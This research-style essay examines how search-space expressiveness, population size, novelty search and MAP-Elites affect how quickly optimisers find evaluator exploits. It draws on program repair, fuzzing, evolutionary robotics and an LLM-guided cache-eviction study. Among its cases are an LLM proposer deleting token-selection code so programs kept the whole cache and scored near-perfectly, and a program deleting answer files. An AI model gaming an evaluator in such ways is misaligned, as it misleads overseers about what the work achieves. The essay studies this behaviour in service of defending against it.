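A loophole in the evaluator matters only if the encoding can express a candidate that uses it. Making the encoding more expressive can therefore make new exploits possible. But it also adds candidates that exploit nothing, and the search uses evaluations on those too.

The table shows what can happen when a search draws candidates at random from a space and somebody then enlarges the space.

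| Search space | Candidates | Exploits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 evaluations |
| Original plus 99 million candidates | 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 evaluations |
| Original plus 1 million candidates | 2 million | 2,000 | 1,000 evaluations |

Both enlarged spaces contain all the original exploits and many new ones. Yet random sampling takes ten times as long to find an exploit in the space of 100 million, because only one in 110,000 of the added candidates is an exploit. Enlarging the space shortens the search only if exploits are more common among the added candidates than in the original space.

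When a search mutates existing candidates, its speed depends instead on the share of one-step changes that reach the target, as the RNA simulations showed. If a candidate has 50 equally likely mutations and one of them produces an exploit, the average wait is 50 evaluations. Adding 450 equally likely mutations that don't produce an exploit raises the average wait to 500, even though the exploit is still one change away. Similarly, the pixel search needed more evaluations than the CPPN search to fool AlexNet, even though pixels can express every picture a CPPN can draw.

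A search space can also contain candidates that mutation cannot reach. Lehman and colleagues describe a swimming creature from Krcah's experiments with a tiny, useless fin on its back. The fin began as a large block in an early ancestor. Mutation in Krcah's system could shrink or move a body part but never remove one, so when the block began to hinder swimming, evolution reduced it to the smallest allowed size. The encoding could express the same creature without a fin, but no series of mutations could produce it from that ancestor.

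### Freedoms that made an exploit possible

In 1997 Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, which let it choose squares over a wide range of distances. It won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game.

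The exponential function made distant moves possible and put them within a few mutations of ordinary ones. If a unit's output is *e*ˣ, raising *x* from 10 to 20 moves the chosen square from roughly 22,000 squares away to 485 million. With a linear output, doubling *x* would only double the distance.

The exploit in Feldt's aircraft brake experiment also depended on very large numbers. His programs controlled the brakes on a cable that stops an aircraft as it lands, setting the pressure anew after every 10 metres of cable. Lehman and colleagues report that some programs produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. Zero force puts no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so these programs got a perfect score.

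This exploit was probably easy to find, which would explain why it appeared almost immediately. A wide range of enormous forces would have caused the overflow, whereas a good controller has to match its pressure to the mass and speed of each aircraft.

Feldt's published experiment was suited to testing the effect of expressiveness. He let programs use the exponential and sine functions in half of his 16 settings, which gave 40 runs with these functions and 40 without. If the simulator had still contained the fault, he could have compared how soon the overflow first appeared in each group. But the best of the 80 programs failed 392 of its 10,000 test cases, so he had presumably repaired the fault by then.

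The program that deleted the files of correct answers was able to change things outside itself. The exploit required an instruction that deletes files and permission to delete those particular files. Lehman and colleagues cite as the source of this case *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, in which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) evolved the low-level instructions of Java and x86 programs. GenProg copies existing code, so it may be able to produce the exploit by copying a single statement if the program already includes a routine for deleting files, and may be unable to produce it otherwise.

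Cheney's soft robots could change how accurately the simulator tested them. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot, and it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells because it treated them as more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

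A fixed time step would have removed this link between body size and accuracy. Cheney and colleagues instead raised the minimum size, changed how the time step was calculated and added damping on contact with the ground. Because they made all three changes, we can't tell whether raising the minimum size was necessary.

Each of these four cases rests on a single anecdote. The accounts explain how a particular freedom made the exploit possible, but none compares runs with that freedom to otherwise identical runs without it. They are therefore much better evidence that expressiveness can create exploits than evidence of how quickly it does so.

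### How much of the space a behaviour fills

In an experiment with light-seeking robots, the search favoured one behaviour because many candidates produced it. That behaviour was a legitimate solution, but the same reasoning applies to exploits.

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, used eight small robots, each with two wheels and two light sensors, in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The textbook way to reach the lamp, from Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles*, is to turn slightly towards the brighter side. Many of the populations instead evolved a looping motion, in which a robot always turns the same way but varies how tightly. The evolved robots reached the light somewhat more often than robots with the researchers' best hand-designed controller.

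Lehman and colleagues write that spinning solutions fill an extremely large part of the genetic space and the textbook solution a tiny part. In the original paper, Watson and colleagues more cautiously suggest that looping may fill a larger share of the space. They also suggest that it may survive mutation better, and they expected selection to favour it because it seemed to perform better. They did not separate these explanations.

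The controller has few enough settings to check part of the claim by counting them. Each wheel's speed depends on two whole-number weights between −8 and 7. One always applies, and the other applies only when the left sensor is brighter. The four weights have 16⁴, or 65,536, possible settings. In 45,800 of them (70%), the robot turns the same way whichever side is brighter. In 6,580 (10%), it turns towards the brighter side. If the textbook solution also requires gentle turns, with wheel speeds differing by no more than two units, only 755 settings (1.2%) qualify.

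These counts are based only on the direction and sharpness of the turns, and robots with many of these settings would never reach the lamp. But the counts support the idea that looping takes up much more of the search space. For random sampling, a 60-to-one difference in the number of settings means the same difference in the average wait. The robots began with every weight at zero, and each mutation changed a weight by at most one, so the number of settings near zero mattered more than the total.

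### What happened when researchers enlarged a search space

The best controlled evidence comes from program repair. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) compared 16 search spaces using the same bugs, tests and time limit. They used 69 of the 105 bugs from the GenProg study and excluded the other 36 as deliberate changes to the software rather than faults.

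The experiments varied three things about the search space. The system could edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements most likely to contain the bug. The conditions it inserted could test only whether a value equals a constant, or could also use "less than" and "greater than" and compare two variables. It could replace a value only with another existing value, or also with a short formula.

Correct patches were rare in every space. None of the spaces contained a correct patch for 45 of the 69 bugs, and no bug had more than four correct patches. Long and Rinard ran two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on each of the other 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per space. The table shows the results for Prophet, counting plausible but incorrect patches as exploits.

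| Search space | Correct patches found | Exploits found | Bugs where a correct patch came first | Bugs where an exploit came first | Bugs with no passing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 20 | 2,740 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 200 statements (standard) | 25 | 2,824 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 300 statements | 25 | 2,810 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| 2,000 statements | 17 | 1,329 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11,396 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
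| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 11 | 8,091 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

In the standard space, Prophet found about 113 exploits for every correct patch. The ratio was about 15 to one for PHP, which had 8,471 tests, and 365 to one for the other programs, none of which had more than 773 tests. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's stronger test suite.

Raising the limit from 200 to 2,000 statements made the search space 11 to 12 times as large, but Prophet found fewer than half as many exploits in 12 hours. The larger space contains every exploit in the smaller one, but Prophet had many more candidates to test, and the added statements were those least likely to be involved in the bug. The number of bugs for which it found no passing patch, correct or not, rose from two to six, so for at least some bugs the larger space delayed the first exploit as well as the first correct patch.

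By contrast, richer conditions quadrupled the number of exploits Prophet found with 200 statements, and the number of bugs where an exploit came first rose from seven to 11. The search space contained correct patches for 19 bugs with or without the richer conditions, but the number of bugs where Prophet reached a correct patch first fell from 15 to 11.

The fourfold increase greatly overstates how much easier it became to find any exploit. Prophet first checks whether some pattern of true and false results for a condition would make the program pass its tests, then looks for conditions that produce that pattern. A richer language offers many more ways to write a condition that gives the same results. Prophet found passing patches for the same number of bugs with and without the richer conditions, so much of the increase probably consists of variations on exploits it could already find.

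SPR searches the same spaces as Prophet but orders candidates by hand-written rules, whereas Prophet uses a model trained on human patches. With 200 statements, the richer conditions did not change how many bugs SPR repaired correctly or incorrectly. With 100 statements, they reduced the number of bugs with no passing patch from five to four and raised the number where an exploit came first by one. This is direct evidence that a richer space can help a search find an exploit within a time limit, but it comes from only one bug.

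These results are an imperfect guide to blind search because Prophet does not test patches in random order. Long and Rinard also calculated what would happen if a developer looked at up to ten of Prophet's passing patches per bug in random order. On average, the developer would find a correct patch for 12.5 bugs in the standard space, 9.6 with richer conditions and 4.5 in the largest space. In Prophet's own order, the figures were 16, 15 and 8. Prophet's ordering therefore does not fully explain why the richer spaces did worse, although a guided search still chose which patches to test.

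The study shows which kind of patch came first, but its summary results do not include the number of evaluations before the first exploit. The study also leaves out the 45 bugs for which no search space contained a correct patch. Any passing patch for those bugs would have been wrong, so the share of exploits across all 69 bugs would probably have been higher.

### Restricting the space as a defence

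Even if a richer search space can contain more exploits, making the space smaller may not prevent them. When Long and Rinard reduced the limit from 200 statements to 100, the space lost all the correct patches for three bugs. Prophet correctly repaired three fewer bugs, and an exploit still came first for seven. SPR correctly repaired two fewer bugs, and an exploit still came first for ten. Kali's much smaller space, which contained only deletions, still held exploits for 24 bugs.

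A restriction helps if it removes a larger share of the exploits than of the other candidates. In the earlier example, exploits are ten times as common as intended solutions, so random sampling finds an exploit first 91% of the time. A limit that removes 90% of the exploits and 10% of the solutions, but few other candidates, makes the average wait for an exploit ten times as long and lowers the chance of finding an exploit first to 53%. Removing half of all candidates at random would, on average, change neither the wait nor that chance.

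Some limits would remove exploits while excluding almost no valid solutions. A real brake has a maximum pressure, so capping the pressure there would exclude no usable controller. A useful move in five-in-a-row is normally close to the existing pieces, so a limit on distance would rarely exclude one. No correct repair needs to delete the answer files, so the test system could make them read-only. A designer can base such limits on what a valid solution needs, without foreseeing a particular exploit.

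Other limits would exclude good solutions. A minimum body size rules out small robots that move by legitimate means. If Watson and colleagues had allowed only the textbook steering method, they would have lost the looping solution, which seemed to work better. Program repair has more freedom when it works with low-level instructions than with source code, and Schulte and colleagues report that this also let them repair previously intractable bugs. Going back to source code to avoid strange side effects would mean losing some of those repairs.

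A narrow space can work very well if it suits the problem. Long and Rinard point to ClearView, a system that learns conditions that hold while a program runs normally. When an attack breaks one of these conditions, ClearView tries repairs that restore it. In a test on ten security holes in Firefox, it patched nine, testing at most three candidate repairs for each. But ClearView handles only certain kinds of fault, and it also uses information from normal runs, so the result does not show how much the restricted space helped by itself.

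A limit also needs software that enforces it. The CacheCraft project designated a region of code as editable but did not enforce the boundary. Even an enforced limit may leave another way to reach the same result. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to only push a small box around. The search found a fast sweep across the table that forced the fingers open around the box, letting the arm carry it.

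Moriarty and Miikkulainen's robot arm took five times as long to evolve with its main motor disabled, which gives a rough idea of how much losing a degree of freedom can slow a search. The comparison is informal because the researchers had also modified the simulator.

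## Do larger populations and longer runs find exploits sooner?

If every evaluation has the same chance of producing an exploit, doubling the population halves the average number of generations needed to find one but leaves the average number of evaluations unchanged. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit, raising the population from 500 to 1,000 would cut the average wait from 200 generations to 100, but the search would still score an average of 100,000 candidates. The larger population saves time only if the researcher can score the extra candidates in parallel.

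A larger population can waste evaluations if the exploit needs several rewarded steps. The search can't build on a change until the next generation, so three successive changes take at least three generations. With 10,000 candidates per generation, those three generations use 30,000 evaluations, ten times as many as in the earlier example of three rewarded steps. Enlarging the population adds samples to each generation without adding the rounds of selection that a longer run provides.

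### One large population or many small runs

A researcher can also divide the same evaluations among several independent runs. This makes no difference if every draw is independent, but it can matter a lot if a run's outcome depends on early luck. In the Avida experiment, the EQU function evolved in 23 of 50 identically treated populations. At that rate, three populations would have had an 84% chance of producing it at least once. Lenski and colleagues did not try a population three times as large, so we can't tell whether that would have been a better use of the same evaluations.

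The separate runs also have to be long enough. If Lenski and colleagues had divided one population's 15,900 generations among 100 runs, each would have lasted 159 generations. The only population with a published date for EQU took about 4,400 generations to evolve it, so all 100 runs would probably have failed.

### Crossing a fitness valley

Population size has a different effect when the steps towards an exploit lower the score. Biologists call this a *fitness valley*, or a *fitness plateau* if the steps leave the score unchanged. A search that keeps only its best candidate rejects every lower-scoring intermediate, so a single mutation has to make all the changes. A population can carry a few lower-scoring intermediates, and one may acquire the missing change before its line dies out.

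Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long this takes in a population of *N* individuals that reproduce without recombination. In the simplest case, two mutations are needed. The first has probability *µ*₀ per individual per generation and lowers fitness by *δ*. The second has probability *µ*₁ and raises fitness to *s* above its original level. In a large population, the average wait in generations is about

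1/(*Nµ*₀*p*), where *p* = ½(√(*δ*² + 4*µ*₁*s*) − *δ*).

Here *p* is the probability that the descendants of one intermediate will include a double mutant that spreads. If the intermediate is almost as fit as the rest, *p* is about √(*µ*₁*s*). A neutral line of descent survives for *T* generations with probability about 1/*T*, and by then it has about *T* members, so it has had roughly *T*² chances to acquire the second mutation. If the intermediate is much less fit, its line rarely grows beyond 1/*δ* members, and *p* falls to about *µ*₁*s*/*δ*.

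A small population usually crosses by another route, in which the poor intermediate takes over by luck and the second mutation then arises among its descendants. In one case that Weissman and colleagues simulated, the first mutation had a probability of one in 100,000 and lowered fitness by 0.7%. The second had a probability of one in a million and gave an advantage of 10%. By their formula, the switch between routes comes at about 890 individuals. The table applies their formulas to four population sizes and counts one evaluation per individual per generation.

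| Population | Usual route | Average generations | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The intermediate takes over first | 240,000 | 24 million |
| 500 | The intermediate takes over first | 900,000 | 450 million |
| 10,000 | A rare intermediate acquires the second mutation | 700,000 | 7 billion |
| 1,000,000 | A rare intermediate acquires the second mutation | 7,000 | 7 billion |

The largest population crosses the fitness valley in by far the fewest generations, but the smallest uses the fewest evaluations. Populations of 500 and 10,000 take more generations than the smallest because they are too large for a low-fitness intermediate to take over easily, but too small to produce many intermediates in each generation.

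A search that rejected every poor intermediate would need about 100 billion evaluations, because both mutations would have to occur together. Letting intermediates survive reduces that number by a factor of about 14 in a population of 10,000. An even larger population acquires both mutations sooner but needs no fewer evaluations.

In this model, many small runs do better than one large population. By the same formulas, the first of 100 separate populations of 100 would cross after about 15,000 generations, whereas one population of 10,000 would take 700,000. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* models an intermediate arrangement, in which small populations occasionally exchange individuals.

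The model overstates how well small populations do, because it has only one path across the valley and leaves out mutations that undo the first step. A real search could move in many other directions after accepting a poor intermediate.

Larger populations have a clearer advantage on wide plateaus, at least when time is measured in generations. Suppose each later mutation has a probability of one in 10,000 and the final advantage is 10%. Adding a third neutral step then makes each intermediate about 5.6 times less likely to lead to success, rather than 10,000 times. This result requires a population well above about 1,800. An exploit with several unrewarded parts may therefore be much easier to reach than if all its parts had to appear in one mutation.

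### Strong selection and rapid takeover

These calculations assume weak selection, but many evolutionary algorithms use strong selection. In tournaments of two, a candidate that scores slightly below all the others can win only if it is drawn against itself. In a population of 10,000, one such intermediate leaves an average of 0.0001 copies in the next generation. Sims's rule, which kept the best fifth, would also have removed any intermediate below that cutoff. With selection this strong, a larger population adds samples but does little to preserve poor intermediates.

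Candidates partway to an exploit can survive by luck if their scores tie with others, so these searches get through steps that leave the score unchanged more easily than steps that lower it. Test suites produce many ties, which could help a search assemble an exploit through steps that earn no reward.

Weaker selection helped populations cross fitness valleys faster in simulations from *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* (2018). Genetically identical individuals in the model differed in fitness, and these differences lasted for several generations. This variation weakened selection against less fit intermediates.

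Harsh selection also reduces variety by letting one candidate's descendants take over. Under the takeover formula for tournaments of two, this takes about 12 generations in a population of 500 and 19 in a population of 50,000, so a hundredfold increase preserves variety for only about seven more generations. The population then consists of close relatives, and partial exploits in other lines of descent are lost unless the search preserves them some other way, such as in an archive of diverse candidates.

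In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ochs and Desai (2015) studied populations that could acquire either a mutation that helped at once or a harmful mutation followed by one that gave a larger advantage. A population could not combine the two routes. Ochs and Desai calculated the chance of each route and compared the results with simulations, using 1,000 trials per setting.

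Medium-sized populations were the most likely to take the easy improvement. In small populations, the harmful mutation could take over by luck. Large populations produced so many carriers of that mutation that they had a good chance of finding the distant candidate before the easy improvement took over. Once the easy improvement began to spread, fewer of the original individuals remained to acquire the harmful mutation, and its carriers had to compete with fitter individuals.

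An intermediate-sized population would therefore be the most likely to settle on an exploit that is the easy improvement, and the least likely to reach one that is across the valley. So the same change in population size can make one exploit more likely and another less likely.

Searches that combine parts of two parents behave differently again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher found in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a little recombination can shorten the time to cross a fitness valley by several orders of magnitude. Frequent recombination breaks up the useful combination, and if the intermediates are also substantially less fit, the crossing time in large populations grows exponentially with population size. A larger population would then need more generations as well as more evaluations.

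### What fuzzing shows about the cost of finding more

Software fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of randomly generated or altered inputs, is the best-measured process similar to exploit discovery. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the number of bugs found depends on the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time.

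The researchers ran LibFuzzer on 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, four times each for six hours per run. They also ran it 20 times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They ran AFL ten times on each of six other programs, usually for 96 hours. To estimate the effect of more machines, they divided the recorded times by the number of machines, so a bug that took an hour on one machine counted as taking 30 minutes on two.

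More machines found the same bugs proportionally faster. In the OSS-Fuzz experiment, 166 runs crashed within six hours on one machine, and Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would reach the same total in under a minute. Finding additional bugs took exponentially more machines, because each doubling added roughly the same number of bugs.

Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of finding that bug within *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ, and the expected number of different bugs found is the sum of these chances over all the bugs. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the most common bug and each further bug is half as common as the one before. Each doubling of the inputs then adds about one bug to the expected total. The law depends on this wide spread of probabilities, and they note that it fails if all the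 bugs are equally likely.

If exploits had the same spread, each repair of the most common one would double the average wait for the next. Doubling the evaluations per hour would still halve the average wait for the first exploit. Nobody seems to have measured whether exploits are spread this way, but studying successive repairs of an evaluator would be a good way to find out.

One of the longest fuzzing runs also shows why it is risky to stop when discoveries slow down. AFL tested libxml2, a library for reading structured text, for 90 days. The amount of new code it reached with each doubling of effort grew at a steady rate, then the rate suddenly changed to a different steady one. A search for exploits may likewise find no new kind for a long time, then reach a part of the space that contains several.

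The analogy with fuzzing fails partly because a crash is easy to detect automatically, whereas the evaluator scores an exploit as a success. The two fuzzers also keep inputs that reach new parts of a program, while an evolutionary search keeps candidates with high scores. If partial exploits score well, the search may reach a complete one much sooner than the fuzzing model would predict.

The extra machines in the study also represent one faster search rather than a larger population, because Böhme and Falk assumed that every machine could use a new find immediately. In a preliminary test, 32 real fuzzers running in parallel covered far more code when they shared a collection of useful inputs than when they didn't. Without sharing, they did little better than 32 fuzzers that kept no such inputs at all.

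Sharing helps fuzzers even though separate populations are better at crossing valleys, because the two searches face different obstacles. Fuzzers keep each input that reaches new code, so when one fuzzer shares an input, the others don't have to find it again. Crossing a valley requires an intermediate that scores worse than its competitors, and it is more likely to survive in a separate population.

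### Random search against GenProg

In 2014, Qi, Mao and colleagues, a different team from the one that checked GenProg's patches for correctness, directly tested whether an evolving population does better than independent samples at program repair. They compared GenProg, which evolves a population of patches, with RSRepair, their random-search alternative, on 24 faulty versions of seven programs. RSRepair needed fewer patch trials in 23 of the 24 cases, and it also needed fewer test executions.

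A patch trial is one evaluation of a candidate patch, so the study uses the right unit. Later checks found that about nine in ten of each system's passing patches were wrong, so the trials probably measure mostly how soon the systems reached exploits. The measure of time to first exploit is inexact because some patches that pass the tests are correct.

The likely reason is that partial repairs seldom raised the score, so GenProg had few improvements to select. It used evaluations on descendants of earlier patches, while RSRepair generated new patches each time. Because RSRepair doesn't use evolution, the comparison can't show how GenProg would have done with a larger or smaller population.

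### CacheCraft

The CacheCraft project comes closer to varying the population, and it also records when an exploit had appeared. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the memory that language models need for long texts. A model uses a *key-value cache* to store information about each token it has read, and this cache can become larger than the model itself. The search evolved short programs that decide which tokens to keep, with another language model proposing changes to the programs.

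The evaluator compressed the cache with each program and tested whether the model could still answer questions about a long text. In the runs that produced exploits, the programs were supposed to discard 83% of the tokens. A good program scores every token, moves the best ones to the end of the list, and returns only those.

In two runs, the language model deleted the short piece of code that selects the last part, so the programs returned every token and compressed nothing. The evaluator did not check the length of the output, so it rewarded them for answering as well as a model with its full cache. They scored 95.6 on the complete benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the full-cache model. The high score made the researchers suspicious, and they found the fault by inspecting which tokens the programs kept. After they restored the missing code, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

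These two runs were among five that started from the same program and ran for 500 iterations each. The search kept its programs on *islands*, separate populations that occasionally exchange good candidates. The *temperature* controls how random the language model's proposals are.

| Islands | Population limit | Temperature | Kept the whole cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.7 | No |
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | No |
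| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | No |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | Yes |

Both exploits came from runs with larger population limits, but this is very weak evidence that population size mattered, because only one run had the smallest limit. If population size had no effect and two of the five runs produced the exploit, there would still be a 60% chance that the run with the smallest limit was not one of them. The three runs with nine islands and a limit of 400 differed only in temperature, and only one of them produced the exploit. That difference may be due to temperature or to luck.

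The other comparisons change several settings at once. The run with 600 programs also had more islands and exchanged programs between them more often than the runs with 400. Poudel and colleagues varied these settings to see whether the search could find a different family of scoring rules, so they had no reason to isolate the effect of population size on exploits.

The populations may never have reached their limits. Each iteration proposed one program, and the paper's estimates of the share that passed the early checks range from 12% to 40%, so at most about 200 of 500 proposals would have entered the population. Limits of 400 and 600 would then have had the same effect, unless copies exchanged between islands filled the remaining places.

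A longer run, with 12 islands, a limit of 600 and 1,500 iterations, produced the exploit again. At iteration 1073, its best program was legitimate and scored about 90.7. By iteration 1264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it, with a score of about 95.6. An earlier copy of that exploit would have beaten the legitimate program, so the exploit probably first entered the population between those two iterations. For the other two runs, we know only that it appeared within 500 iterations.

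The code that selects tokens was supposed to be off limits in this run, but the search software did not enforce this. Poudel and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the length check. In one appendix they list it among the rules for the long run, but in another they attribute the exploit to its absence.

The long run shows that a search can produce legitimate improvements for more than 1,000 evaluations before an exploit takes the lead. If the run had stopped at 500 iterations, it would have been censored. But it differed from the shorter runs in its temperature and the code it was meant to edit, so its later exploit does not show that larger populations take longer to find exploits. Poudel and colleagues started two more runs of the same length with different random seeds, but both stalled before saving any results.

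The three exploits took at most 3,764 iterations to find, including 1,500 iterations from three short runs that produced none. That suggests an average of at least one exploit per 1,255 iterations, if we ignore the differences between the runs. If the rate were constant at one per 1,255, a run of 500 iterations would have a 33% chance of producing an exploit and a run of 1,500 would have a 70% chance. Researchers could therefore see exploits much more often in longer runs, even if the rate per evaluation is the same.

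Measuring the effect of population size would take many more runs with every other setting held constant. If 20% of runs produced an exploit at one population size and 60% did at another, researchers would need about 23 runs at each size for an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. They would also need to let the populations fill and record the iteration at which each exploit first appeared.

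## Do novelty search and MAP-Elites find exploits sooner?

Enlarging a population preserves little variety if one candidate's descendants can take it over within a dozen generations. Novelty search and MAP-Elites are designed to preserve variety. Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, and MAP-Elites makes candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. Both should find an exploit sooner than a score-driven search if the route to it passes through low-scoring candidates, and later if the score rises steadily along the route. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments comparing these methods have measured how long they take to find ordinary solutions, not exploits.

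### How novelty search works

Lehman and colleagues report that an experience Kenneth Stanley had on Picbreeder inspired novelty search, a method that has no target. Stanley was breeding pictures, starting from one that looked like an alien's face, when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and resembled the wheels of a car. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give a full account of the method. The researcher first chooses how to describe behaviour, for example by the place where a robot stops. The program runs each candidate, records its behaviour, and compares it with the behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty score is the average distance to the *k* nearest of these:

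*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)],

where *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are the nearest neighbours of *x*. Candidates with high novelty scores become parents, and any candidate above a fixed threshold enters the archive permanently. The task's own score has no influence on selection, though the program still checks whether each candidate has solved the task.

Suppose robots move along a corridor, *k* is 2 and the threshold is 2 metres. The archive holds robots that stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 7 metres, and we can ignore the current population. A robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 metre from its nearest neighbour and 2 metres from the next, so its novelty is 1.5. Another robot triggers a fault in the simulator that throws it to 12 metres. Its novelty is 7, so it enters the archive and is likely to become a parent. A second robot thrown to the same place has a novelty of 2.5 and also enters,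 but a third has a novelty of zero.

Novelty search therefore rewards an odd exploit when it first appears but soon stops rewarding it. A search that scored robots by distance would keep rewarding the exploit and fill its population with thrown robots. So even if novelty search produces the first exploit early, it puts little selection pressure on refining it.

### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites keeps the task's score but uses it only to compare candidates that behave similarly. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues describe the cycle in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020). The researcher divides the possible behaviours into cells, and the program fills some of them with random candidates. It then picks a stored candidate at random, alters a copy, and evaluates the copy to get its score and behaviour. The behaviour determines the copy's cell. If that cell is empty, the program stores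 the copy there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two candidates scored higher.

For example, suppose the score is a creature's speed and the cells divide creatures by height. Suppose also that only very tall creatures gain speed by toppling, because medium-sized ones fall too awkwardly.

| Height | Speed at the start | After the first copy | After the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
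| 1 to 2 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 3 m | Empty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Over 3 m | Empty | Empty | 1.2 |

The first copy is a slow creature 2.4 metres tall. A search that kept only the two fastest creatures would delete it, but MAP-Elites stores it because its cell is empty. The second copy descends from it, stands 3.5 metres tall and topples at high speed. By keeping the slow creature, MAP-Elites has crossed a fitness valley and reached an exploit, the toppling creature. The exploit then becomes the parent of only about a quarter of later copies, and the three shorter creatures keep their cells.

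### What a divided budget costs

The same protection slows the search when the search doesn't need it. Suppose an exploit takes two changes, each with a probability of one in 1,000 when the right parent is chosen. Suppose also that the intermediate candidate has its own cell and that no other stored candidate leads to the exploit. With 100 filled cells, MAP-Elites picks the right parent once every 100 evaluations on average, so each change takes about 100,000 evaluations.

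| Search | If both changes raise the score | If the first change lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the best candidate | 2,000 evaluations | 1,000,000 evaluations |
| MAP-Elites, 100 filled cells | 200,000 evaluations | 200,000 evaluations |
| MAP-Elites, 1,000 filled cells | 2,000,000 evaluations | 2,000,000 evaluations |

With 100 cells, MAP-Elites is a hundred times slower on the easy route and five times faster across the valley. With more than 500 cells, it is slower on both routes. These figures underestimate MAP-Elites' speed, because its archive has fewer filled cells early in a run and several cells may lead to the same exploit. But they show that dividing behaviour more finely can delay an exploit.

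Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out the same weakness, that selection pressure falls as the archive fills. Some variants choose a parent more often if its recent offspring have entered the archive. If an exploit and its relatives keep improving their cells, such a variant would give them a larger share of the evaluations.

Both methods also depend on which behaviours the researcher chose to measure. If a search measured only program length and running time, GenProg's program that deleted the files of correct answers might be ordinary in both, so novelty search would ignore it despite its perfect score. MAP-Elites would store it because it would score higher than the program already in its cell, but would not specially protect the half-finished versions that came before it.

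### Evidence from deceptive mazes

A score is *deceptive* if it rises along paths that lead away from the best candidates. Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with deceptive scores. A small neural network steered a simulated robot that had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. They evolved the networks with NEAT, which starts with simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

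The objective-driven search rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal. Dead ends near the goal therefore earned good scores, and in the hard maze a robot had to move through much lower-scoring areas to get out. Novelty search described each robot by its final position. A third search assigned scores at random. Each search ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved | Average evaluations |
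|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | Not given |
| Random scores | 21 | Not given | 4 | Not given |

In the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as objective-driven search. In the hard maze, the averages cover only successful runs. When failed runs are included, novelty search used about 42,000 evaluations per success, and objective-driven search used more than three million. Rewarding closeness to the goal helped no more than selecting at random.

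Individual runs varied widely. In the medium maze, the standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, larger than the average.

In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with 50 runs per method and added a harder maze. They also tested their own method, Sugar Search, which scatters rewards at random over the maze and gives each one only to the first robot that reaches it. This makes robots spread out without any measure of novelty. Each run had a population of 250 and lasted at most 1,200 generations. The table gives the number of successful runs and their average length in generations.

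| Maze | Objective-driven | Novelty search | Sugar Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 50 runs, 17.6 | 50 runs, 10.4 | 50 runs, 11.7 |
| Hard | 0 runs | 23 runs, 237.7 | 35 runs, 153.3 |
| Super-hard | 0 runs | 14 runs, 345.3 | 24 runs, 280.4 |

In the hard maze, successful runs of novelty search took about 1.6 times as long as those of Sugar Search. Counting the generations spent on failed runs raises the ratio to about 2.5, because novelty search failed more often. Its 23 successes came early, after an average of 238 generations, compared with the roughly 530 expected if the chance of success had stayed constant throughout each run. Many of the failed runs had probably become stuck, so running them longer might not have helped much.

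Novelty search solved the hard maze in almost every run for Lehman and Stanley but in fewer than half for Herel and colleagues, who allowed slightly more evaluations. Herel and colleagues used fixed-size networks, different sensors and a different mutation scheme. Such choices can evidently greatly affect the success rate even when the reward for novelty stays the same.

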